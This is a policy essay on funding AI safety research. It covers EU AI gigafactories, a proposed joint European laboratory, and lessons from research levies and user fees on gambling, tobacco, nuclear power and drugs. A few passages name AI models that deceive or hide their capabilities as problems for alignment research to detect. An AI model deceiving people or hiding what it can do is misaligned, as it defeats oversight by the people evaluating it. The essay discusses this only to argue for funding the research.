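Bids for one group of gigafactories were due on 3 December. According to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026), the deadline for the other is now 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to commit funding. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the Commission hopes to have the sites working by mid-2028.

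Supporters of a real laboratory are disappointed. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece on the research news site Science Business, argues that Europe needs one research centre on the scale of other big science projects. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Pataki and Reddel warn that catching up will cost more the longer the EU waits. No government has yet funded a joint laboratory devoted to safety, let alone one with a monopoly.

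### The case against American companies

European politicians usually object to American AI companies because they are foreign and Europe depends on them, not because they are careless. Von der Leyen said in 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026) lists the benefits as "technological leadership, resilience and strategic autonomy".

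European AI firms make the same argument more bluntly. In March 2026, the German association KI Bundesverband (2026) and its allies asked EuroHPC JU to reject any bidding group dominated by a large non-European cloud company. Nokia is bidding with four other firms to run a gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Its head of government relations said that "Europe’s AI ambitions depend on infrastructure it can trust".

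This largely avoids the American problem of AI funding looking like a gift to AI companies. A European voter who dislikes OpenAI can support a subsidy for Nokia, because the money goes to one of OpenAI's potential competitors. Dislike of the companies is therefore easier to turn into public spending in Europe, but also easier to turn into the wrong kind of spending for safety, because the remedy for dependence on a foreign supplier is a domestic one. If politicians' main complaint were that the companies take too many risks, the remedy would be inspectors and safety researchers, and European developers would need oversight too.

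There is little evidence that voters' feelings about AI companies caused any of this spending. The Commission had other reasons, such as slow economic growth and doubts about the United States as an ally, and officials would probably have wanted European data centres even if AI companies had been popular. Petropoulos and colleagues present distrust as a business opportunity. They note that organisations that trust AI are more likely to adopt it, so Europe could gain by making AI that its hospitals and manufacturers trust.

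The gigafactories may not give Europe much independence from American companies. According to Quartz (2026), the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, all American, so that bidders can get chips. Open Future points out that large American cloud companies may also become a gigafactory's main early customers, and that the services they run there may fall outside the gigafactory's sovereignty rules. Politicians promoted the programme as a way to gain independence from American companies. If it ends up renting computers to them, European voters might feel about it as some of NAIRR's critics felt about NAIRR.

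### Safety science or a domestic industry?

So far Europe is mostly funding a domestic AI industry. The gigafactory tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", and bidders have to show that they can find customers. The safety requirement applies to users, who will have to follow EU standards on safety, security and ethics when they develop AI in the gigafactories, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. This requirement may prevent some harm, but it doesn't fund research into problems such as how to detect deception in a model.

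RAISE looks better suited to alignment research, since part of it is for basic research on AI itself. But CORDIS's *Apply AI* doesn't mention safety in its description of the main call for that research. The call asks leading institutes to push "the frontier of the domain" and ensure Europe's technological sovereignty. According to Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*, it supports an EU strategy that aims "to advance core AI capabilities". A team could still propose interpretability work, and judges might like it, but they could just as well give all the money to people who want to make AI more powerful.

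The cheapest improvement would be to reserve some of the gigafactories' computing time for safety research, which would require no extra construction. The European Commission has set aside €600 million from its research budget for scientists to use the gigafactories, according to its *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*. A tenth of that would give safety science €60 million of computing, more than the EU AI Office's initial budget. Safety researchers would also need salaries, which the gigafactory tender doesn't provide.

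### Objections to a joint laboratory

Unlike CERN, which had no corporate competitors in the search for the Higgs boson, a European AI laboratory would compete with companies that have far more money. The blueprint's €30–35 billion comes to €10–12 billion a year, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025.

Petropoulos and colleagues reply that the Chinese company DeepSeek did well with relatively few resources, so the richest competitor won't always win. But richer companies can copy a cheaper method and run it on more chips. A European laboratory might still succeed by building specialised systems or by serving customers who refuse to depend on American firms, but promising taxpayers that it would lead in general-purpose AI would be unwise.

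The objection is much weaker against a safety laboratory, which would face little competition in doing the work that companies neglect. However, the laboratory would need companies' permission to study their best models, whereas CERN owns the accelerators its scientists use. Governments could solve this by legally requiring developers to provide access, at least if they want to sell in the member countries.

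AI companies pay far more than most public bodies. The EU AI Office had trouble finding a lead scientific adviser, and EuroHPC JU missed its 2023 recruitment target, ending the year with only 36 staff. Petropoulos and colleagues respond that EU law allows a "joint undertaking", the type of body they recommend, to set its own pay, and that EuroHPC JU chose stricter terms than it had to.

A laboratory of the proposed size would find it harder to defend its researchers' salaries in public than to pay them. After paying for data centres, it would have €5–10 billion left over three years, or at least €1.7 billion a year. A thousand researchers who each cost €1 million a year would use €1 billion of that. But voters who resent rich AI engineers at OpenAI may resent them more on a government payroll, and a minister might give in and lower the pay. A safety laboratory could manage with fewer people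 and might attract some who don't want to work for the companies, but it would still have to compete with other employers for the best of them.

Physicists can publish nearly everything they find at CERN because other countries can't do much harm with it. But a method for making AI more capable could help a hostile government, and a valuable model could make one member country's companies rich at another's expense. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore propose two levels of membership. Full members would pay more, vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work. The board could suspend or expel a country that leaked technology.

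This deals with outsiders better than with quarrels among the full members. If France and Germany each paid billions, each would want data centres on its own territory and licences for its own firms. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that governments might favour projects that help their domestic industries, and therefore propose limiting governments to broad strategy. But governments are unlikely to let a manager decide which company gets a model worth billions. Safety results would cause fewer fights over profit, though some could still help attackers.

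Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, raised a more practical objection in Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). He thought the EU should make the most of what it already has, including EuroHPC JU, "instead of reinventing the wheel". This is sensible advice about computing, and the Commission has largely followed it. It is less useful for alignment research, because EuroHPC JU's role is to provide computing, not to decide what scientists should find out about deceptive models.

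A new treaty would also take time. Two and a half years passed between the first agreement to plan CERN and when its convention took effect, even though the countries' representatives approved the draft unanimously (CERN's *The convention is complete*). A joint undertaking can be quicker, as EuroHPC JU was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it.

A public laboratory could make AI more dangerous by speeding up its development. A European rival would add another well-funded competitor, and American companies could point to it as a reason not to slow down. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the laboratory follow a strict safety framework, with tighter security as its models become more capable, and hope that other developers would copy the framework. They might, but if caution made the laboratory fall behind, its members would press it to loosen the rules, since they would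 be paying for economic results.

A safety laboratory would add less to the race, but it still carries risks. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread technology with dangerous uses, and that leading companies might do less safety work of their own if a public body did it for them. Suggested remedies include strict limits on membership, good information security, and advisory or part-time posts for the companies' own safety researchers. Those posts would keep the companies involved but also give them influence over the body studying them, so the laboratory would need firm rules on conflicts of interest.

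Hogarth's island is the only version designed to stop the race. If only friendly countries joined, it would be one more competitor. It would work only if the United States and China both banned their own companies from competing with it, and there is little chance of that soon because the Speaker of the House opposes even a moratorium.

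## What happened to research and oversight in other disliked industries

No government has yet charged AI companies a levy for safety research, so nobody knows how long the money would last once voters became angry about something else. Other industries give some idea. British gambling companies and American tobacco companies had to pay large sums after years of public hostility. American nuclear research shrank after a famous accident. American drug companies began paying fees while they were still popular, so comparing them with the others helps show how much hostility matters.

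### Gambling in Britain

In 2010, 48% of people in Britain agreed that gambling was fair and could be trusted, according to the industry's regulator, the Gambling Commission. By 2019 only 29% did. More recently, Fowler and Buckley (2026), in *Ending a Losing Streak*, found that nearly two-thirds of Britons think gambling has a negative effect on people. (A group that campaigns against gambling advertising paid for the research.)

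In 2005, Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a levy on gambling companies, but they didn't use it for 20 years. Instead, the Gambling Commission required each company to donate every year to research, prevention or treatment, but had no power to set the amount. Most of the money went through a charity called GambleAware.

| Year | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Around 2013 | Donations | About £6 million |
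| 2020/21 | Donations to GambleAware | £19.1 million |
| 2021/22 | Donations to GambleAware | £34.7 million |
| 2022/23 | Donations to GambleAware | £46.5 million |
| 2023/24 | Donations to GambleAware | £49.5 million |
| 2025/26 | Levy | Just under £120 million |

(The earliest figure is from LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026), and the next two are from GambleAware's *2023/24 supporters*, which leaves out payments that companies made to settle cases with the regulator.)

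Donations rose steeply before the levy existed, mainly because the four largest companies promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% to 1% of their yield (what gamblers stake minus what they win back). Campaigners were already demanding a levy, so the threat of one probably brought in a lot of money. But by 2023/24 those four companies were giving 94% of the total, according to GambleAware, and they could still decide who received it.

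In June 2020 the gambling industry's trade body announced that money promised to one charity would go to GambleAware instead. Wardle, Banks and other academics who studied gambling protested to ministers. Their *Open letter from UK based academic scientists to the secretaries of state* argued that choosing whom to fund is a form of influence, and that nobody can plan long-term work around money that may be moved at short notice. They asked for a levy, with independent research funders awarding the money for research. Goldsmiths' *Fair Game*, which drew on 109 researchers, industry staff and others, had already found that funders favoured "banal questions" and that researchers who wanted to ask critical ones risked getting no funding. Bowden-Jones, Hook and colleagues (2022), in *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom*, pointed out that many universities and scientists couldn't accept the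 industry's donations because of their own rules or the apparent conflict of interest.

The government accepted much of this in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024). It said that many companies weren't paying their fair share, and that people believed the industry had too much influence over how the money was used. Distrust of the companies was therefore an official reason for the levy, but not for the administration's request for more CAISI funding.

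The levy began in April 2025. Online companies pay 1.1% of their yield from the previous year, casinos and betting shops 0.5%, bingo halls 0.2% and family arcades 0.1%, according to the government's guide, *Statutory gambling levy*. Officials chose these rates partly because some kinds of gambling are more closely associated with harm, and partly because premises are expensive to run. This crudely ties the charge to the risk of harm without measuring each company's risk. An AI levy could similarly charge developers of the most capable models a higher rate than firms that make weaker ones.

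The gambling levy raised more in its first year than the £90–100 million a year ministers had expected. The whole market's yield grew by 4.4% to £17.46 billion in fiscal 2026 (Dawson, 2026, *Britain’s gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026*). The levy takes about 0.7% of that yield and evidently didn't stop the industry from growing.

Research receives 20% of the money, prevention 30% and treatment 50%. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, expects to spend £20–25 million a year on gambling research for five years. That is nearly as much each year as the £27 million Britain's Alignment Project has received in total.

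Arguments about industry influence continued after the levy was introduced. UKRI's first large call, for a £10 million research centre, asked applicants to form partnerships with outside organisations, which could include companies. Campaigners also complained that the research topics focused on the weaknesses of individual gamblers rather than on the products. UKRI revised the details seven times and said it would allow work with gambling companies only where it was essential to a project, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025).

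Some academics wanted to bar anyone who had recently taken GambleAware's money. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that this would rule out nearly every established researcher. Of the 48 people who signed the 2020 letter, 17 declared funding from GambleAware, which partly supports his point. One of them was Heather Wardle, who now leads the levy-funded centre. A public fund for alignment research would have the same problem, since many of the people who know the subject best have worked for AI companies or used their money.

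Charities had trouble too. LabourList complained in April 2026 that some independent groups couldn't apply to the first round of prevention funding. Tupikova (2026) reports in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund* that health officials added seven groups to England's prevention fund in November, bringing the total to 40.

Paying the levy didn't reduce political pressure on the companies either. In *Gambling Harm* (2026), published 17 months after the levy began, the House of Lords Liaison Committee called for a comprehensive ban on gambling advertising and said the ban would shrink the industry.

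### Tobacco in the United States

Americans already deeply distrusted tobacco companies when the states sued them in the 1990s to recover the cost of treating smokers. In 1994 the heads of seven companies told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive, and leaked documents then showed that company scientists had long known it was. In a 1997 Harris poll, only about a third of Americans thought tobacco companies served their customers well.

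The four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states in November 1998. They agreed to pay the states every year forever, with base payments totaling more than $204 billion by 2025 before adjustments, according to Massachusetts's summary, *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*.

The companies also had to close their own research bodies. The largest, the Council for Tobacco Research, had funded scientists for decades, and company lawyers had picked some of its projects because they would help in court. The settlement also forbids the companies from agreeing among themselves to suppress research (Idaho Attorney General's Office, 2018). The council is the worst precedent for relying on company gifts, because it paid for plenty of respectable science while helping the industry sustain doubt about the dangers of smoking.

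A new independent foundation took over the job of informing the public. Tobacco companies had to give it $25 million a year for ten years, partly to commission studies of why young people smoke, according to the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2019). They also paid $300 million a year for public education until 2003, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group. After that, they owed the $300 million only if the companies in the settlement held at least 99.05% of the market. Smaller competitors had pushed their share below that level, so the payments stopped.

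The foundation began with a few years of company money, survived by saving and investing, and still operates more than 25 years later as Truth Initiative. Its publication *The Master Settlement Agreement* credits the foundation's advertising with keeping 2.5 million young people from smoking between 2015 and 2018. That is the foundation's own account, and changes in cigarette prices and smoking bans may also have contributed.

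The states received far more money than the foundation and mostly spent it on other things. US Tobacco Atlas' *The Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* notes that the settlement didn't specify how they should use it. North Carolina gave half of its share to a foundation for communities that depended on growing tobacco. Several states sold their future payments to investors to cover budget shortfalls.

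The states will collect $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes in fiscal 2026 and spend 3.4% of it on preventing smoking and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That percentage makes the states look somewhat worse than they are, because two-thirds of the revenue is ordinary tax that nobody had promised to spend on tobacco control. The Campaign's *Total FY2026 State Tobacco Prevention Spending vs. State Tobacco Revenue* lists $728.6 million in spending and $7 billion in settlement payments, so the spending equals about 10% of the settlement money. It is still less than a quarter of the $3.3 billion that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends.

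Congress designed a better funding stream in 2009, when it put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of regulating tobacco and charged tobacco companies a user fee to pay for the work. The law fixes the total, which has been $712 million a year since fiscal 2019, and divides it among the companies mainly by market share, so the FDA's income doesn't fall when people smoke less. The fee also pays for research, including a long-running study that began with about 46,000 people. But Congress listed the kinds of tobacco product subject to the fee, and e-cigarettes weren't on the list, so their makers pay nothing for them. An AI levy that named particular kinds of model could go out of date much faster.

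Fees don't protect a regulator from cuts by its own government either. In 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many of the FDA's tobacco staff, even though fees from tobacco companies funded them. It also ended the CDC's advertising campaign featuring former smokers, according to the American Lung Association's *State of Tobacco Control 2026*. Both cuts happened even though tobacco companies were as disliked as ever.

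### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In polls by CBS News and the New York Times, approval of building more nuclear plants fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% just after the accident, and to 34% in 1986 after the much worse disaster at Chernobyl.

Public money for nuclear research fell even further. In the late 1970s the Department of Energy spent roughly $1 billion a year on nuclear fission research, much of it on breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they use. By fiscal 1998 Congress was providing almost nothing for new research. The work restarted the following year with a small programme of about $19 million.

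The market for reactors had collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Electricity companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, four in 1975 and two in 1978. The oil crisis of 1973 had made energy more expensive, and growth in electricity demand dropped from about 7% a year to about 3%, so the companies no longer needed so many plants. They also had to borrow at high interest rates for projects that kept running late. They later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

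High oil prices made Congress want alternatives to imported oil, so it kept nuclear research well funded for a few years after the Three Mile Island accident. The large cuts came in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration reduced spending on energy research and oil became cheap again.

Solar power was popular, but federal spending on solar research also fell by well over half in the early 1980s. Judging by this rough comparison, unpopularity probably wasn't the main reason for the nuclear cuts. The largest nuclear project, the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, lost its funding in 1983 after its estimated cost had risen from about $400 million to several billion. Few reactors were on order, so there was also no uranium shortage for a breeder to relieve.

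Public opinion may have mattered more later, when it discouraged orders for new plants and left the research with few defenders. In 1993 President Clinton told Congress that he was ending programmes "no longer needed, such as nuclear power research and development". A year later Congress stopped work on a reactor design whose prototype had shown it could shut itself down safely after losing its cooling pumps. Research that could have made nuclear power safer ended along with the rest because it was funded from a budget for developing the technology.

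The Nuclear Regulatory Commission spent around $200 million a year on safety research in the early 1980s, when it had the Three Mile Island accident to study, but only a fraction of that by the late 1990s. The nuclear industry responded to the accident by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants. The institute is strict by most accounts, but it doesn't publish its reports on individual plants.

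In 1990, Congress required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover nearly all of its costs from the companies it regulates. Congress did this to reduce the federal deficit, not out of anger at the industry. In fiscal 2024, fees covered roughly 85% of the NRC's budget of about $944 million.

The fees haven't made the NRC independent of politicians, because Congress still decides its budget every year and the NRC then bills the companies. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, a strong supporter of nuclear power who led the subcommittee in charge of that budget, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the NRC changed its approach. The NRC soon adopted a new inspection system that resembled what the industry had proposed. The plants' safety records were improving at the time, so the change may have been justified. If this was regulatory capture, it happened through the appropriations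 process. A fee that depends on yearly approval by Congress would leave CAISI open to the same kind of threat.

### Prescription drugs and the FDA

Drug companies have paid user fees to the FDA since 1992, when the main complaint was that the agency took too long to approve drugs. People with AIDS were among those angriest at the agency. The companies agreed to pay if the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews.

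In the 1997 Harris poll, 79% of Americans thought drug companies served their customers well. By 2004 only 44% did, and in a 2023 Gallup poll only 18% had a positive view of the industry. Even so, the FDA's fee to apply for approval of a new drug rose from $100,000 in fiscal 1993 to more than $4 million in fiscal 2025. Fees on new drugs now raise about $1.4 billion a year, and together with the separate fees on generic drugs they pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines.

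Congress included a safeguard that would suit CAISI. The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for drug reviews above a minimum that rises with inflation. Without this rule, Congress could cut a dollar of public money for every dollar that companies paid, leaving the FDA no better off. But the rule also meant that when the FDA's overall budget was tight, managers had to protect drug reviews by spending less on other work, such as inspecting food.

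The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report also found that safety problems led the FDA to withdraw 3.5% of the drugs approved in the first eight years of fees, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before. That difference is far too small to show that fees made approvals less safe.

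FDA reviews seem to have sped up in large part because the agency had more staff. In a 2003 study in Health Affairs, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that reviews got faster when the FDA had more staff, whether companies or taxpayers funded the positions.

The best-known evidence of harm from the deadlines comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), which compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the true figure could be much lower or higher, and FDA staff disputed the data. But the pattern is what you would expect if reviewers rushed to finish on time.

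Even so, the faster reviews may have done more good than harm. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that earlier access to drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while withdrawn drugs had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The first figure depends on how much good the new drugs did, which is hard to measure, but even its low end is more than twice the loss.

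A deadline would put the same pressure on a taxpayer-funded agency, so the effects of deadlines don't show that company money corrupts reviewers. The companies get their influence by negotiating the FDA's goals with it every five years, before Congress renews the fees they pay. If Congress didn't renew the fees, the agency would have to lay off much of its staff, so it can't easily refuse what the companies want.

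For the first ten years, the FDA couldn't use the fees it collected from drug companies to monitor side effects in drugs already on sale. The companies had paid for faster reviews, and the FDA's work on those grew while its safety monitoring fell behind. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx, which had raised the risk of heart attacks for many patients. In 2007, after a public outcry, Congress removed the limits on spending the fees on monitoring and added more money for it. Hostility to the companies improved how the FDA could use the fees, though it hadn't created them.

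The danger for an AI evaluator would be letting developers negotiate its deadlines. Under OpenAI's plan for CAISI, a company could release its model if the tests weren't finished in time. That would put more pressure on CAISI's staff than drug reviewers face, because a drug company has to keep waiting when the FDA is late.

### When the money lasted

| | Were the companies unpopular when it began? | Who decides how to spend it | Result |
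|---|---|---|---|
| **Gambling levy, 2025** | Yes | Research and health bodies | £20–25 million a year for research until 2030 |
| **Tobacco settlement, 1998** | Yes | State legislatures | Little of the money goes to tobacco control |
| **Tobacco user fee, 2009** | Yes | The FDA | $712 million a year, but staff cuts in 2025 |
| **Nuclear research grants** | No | Congress, every year | Almost gone by 1998, mostly for other reasons |
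| **Nuclear regulator's fees, 1990** | Yes | Congress, every year | Still pay for most of the regulator |
| **Drug user fees, 1992** | No | The FDA, on terms it negotiates with companies | Have grown for more than 30 years |

Public hostility toward an industry led to lasting research funding when a law reserved the money for research. People were at least as angry at tobacco companies as at gambling companies, and the tobacco settlement raised far more than the gambling levy, but state legislators were free to spend the settlement money on roads or schools, and they did so. Advocates who want to use anger at AI companies to fund alignment research should therefore make sure the law reserves the money for that research from the start.

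Dedicated charges also seem to survive large changes in public opinion. Drug fees continued as drug companies became unpopular, and the NRC's fees continued as nuclear power regained public support, which reached 61% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup poll. This fits Wilson's view that public opinion matters most when a policy is new. After that, the regulator, the people it pays and often the companies have reasons to keep the arrangement. The gambling levy hasn't yet been through a large change in opinion, but voters may care about other issues by the time the government reviews it, which it plans to do by 2030.

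These cases can't show how often hostility toward an industry leads to research money, because they leave out industries where it hasn't. Social media companies, for example, have been unpopular in the United States for years but pay no federal levy for research into the harm they may do.

The nuclear case comes closest to showing that hostility can shrink a whole field, but AI is in a very different position. Nuclear research lost its purpose when companies stopped ordering reactors, whereas AI companies are growing fast and governments fear falling behind China. The more useful lesson is that safety research placed inside a programme to promote AI, as it would be in Europe's gigafactories, may disappear when politicians lose interest in the programme.

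### Researchers need the companies' models

Tobacco researchers can buy cigarettes in a shop, but much of AI safety research requires more access than researchers get by paying to use a released model or downloading a published one. To find out whether a model is hiding what it can do, they may need to examine its internal calculations, compare versions from different stages of training, or test it before release. Only the developer can allow this for the most advanced models. A levy could therefore fund hundreds of alignment researchers who can't study the systems that worry people most.

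Gambling research has a milder form of the same problem. Goldsmiths found that the companies had the most accurate data on gambling and rarely shared it. The levy makes them pay for research but doesn't require them to share data. A company that has to pay anyway and expects unwelcome findings has little reason to help researchers.

The law gives drug and nuclear regulators access to what they oversee, so they don't depend on companies' goodwill. A drug company has to give the FDA detailed trial data before it can sell a drug, and FDA staff often repeat the analysis. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every working nuclear plant. An AI levy would do much more good if the same law required developers to give CAISI and approved outside researchers secure access to their models. Companies could fairly object that wider access makes theft more likely, so researchers might have to work on company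 premises or in a government laboratory.

AI also differs from tobacco and gambling in who gains from the research. Alignment research may help companies sell AI, so opponents of public funding can call it a subsidy. That objection didn't apply to research on smoking, which made cigarettes harder to sell. The possible commercial benefit also gives AI companies a reason to cooperate that tobacco companies didn't have.

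The slow pace of these reforms is a bigger problem for AI than it was for the other industries. British ministers waited 20 years to use their power to charge gambling companies, but gambling changed slowly enough that the research was still useful when the money came. If Congress created a similar power over AI companies in 2027 and it went unused for as long, the first payments would arrive in 2047.
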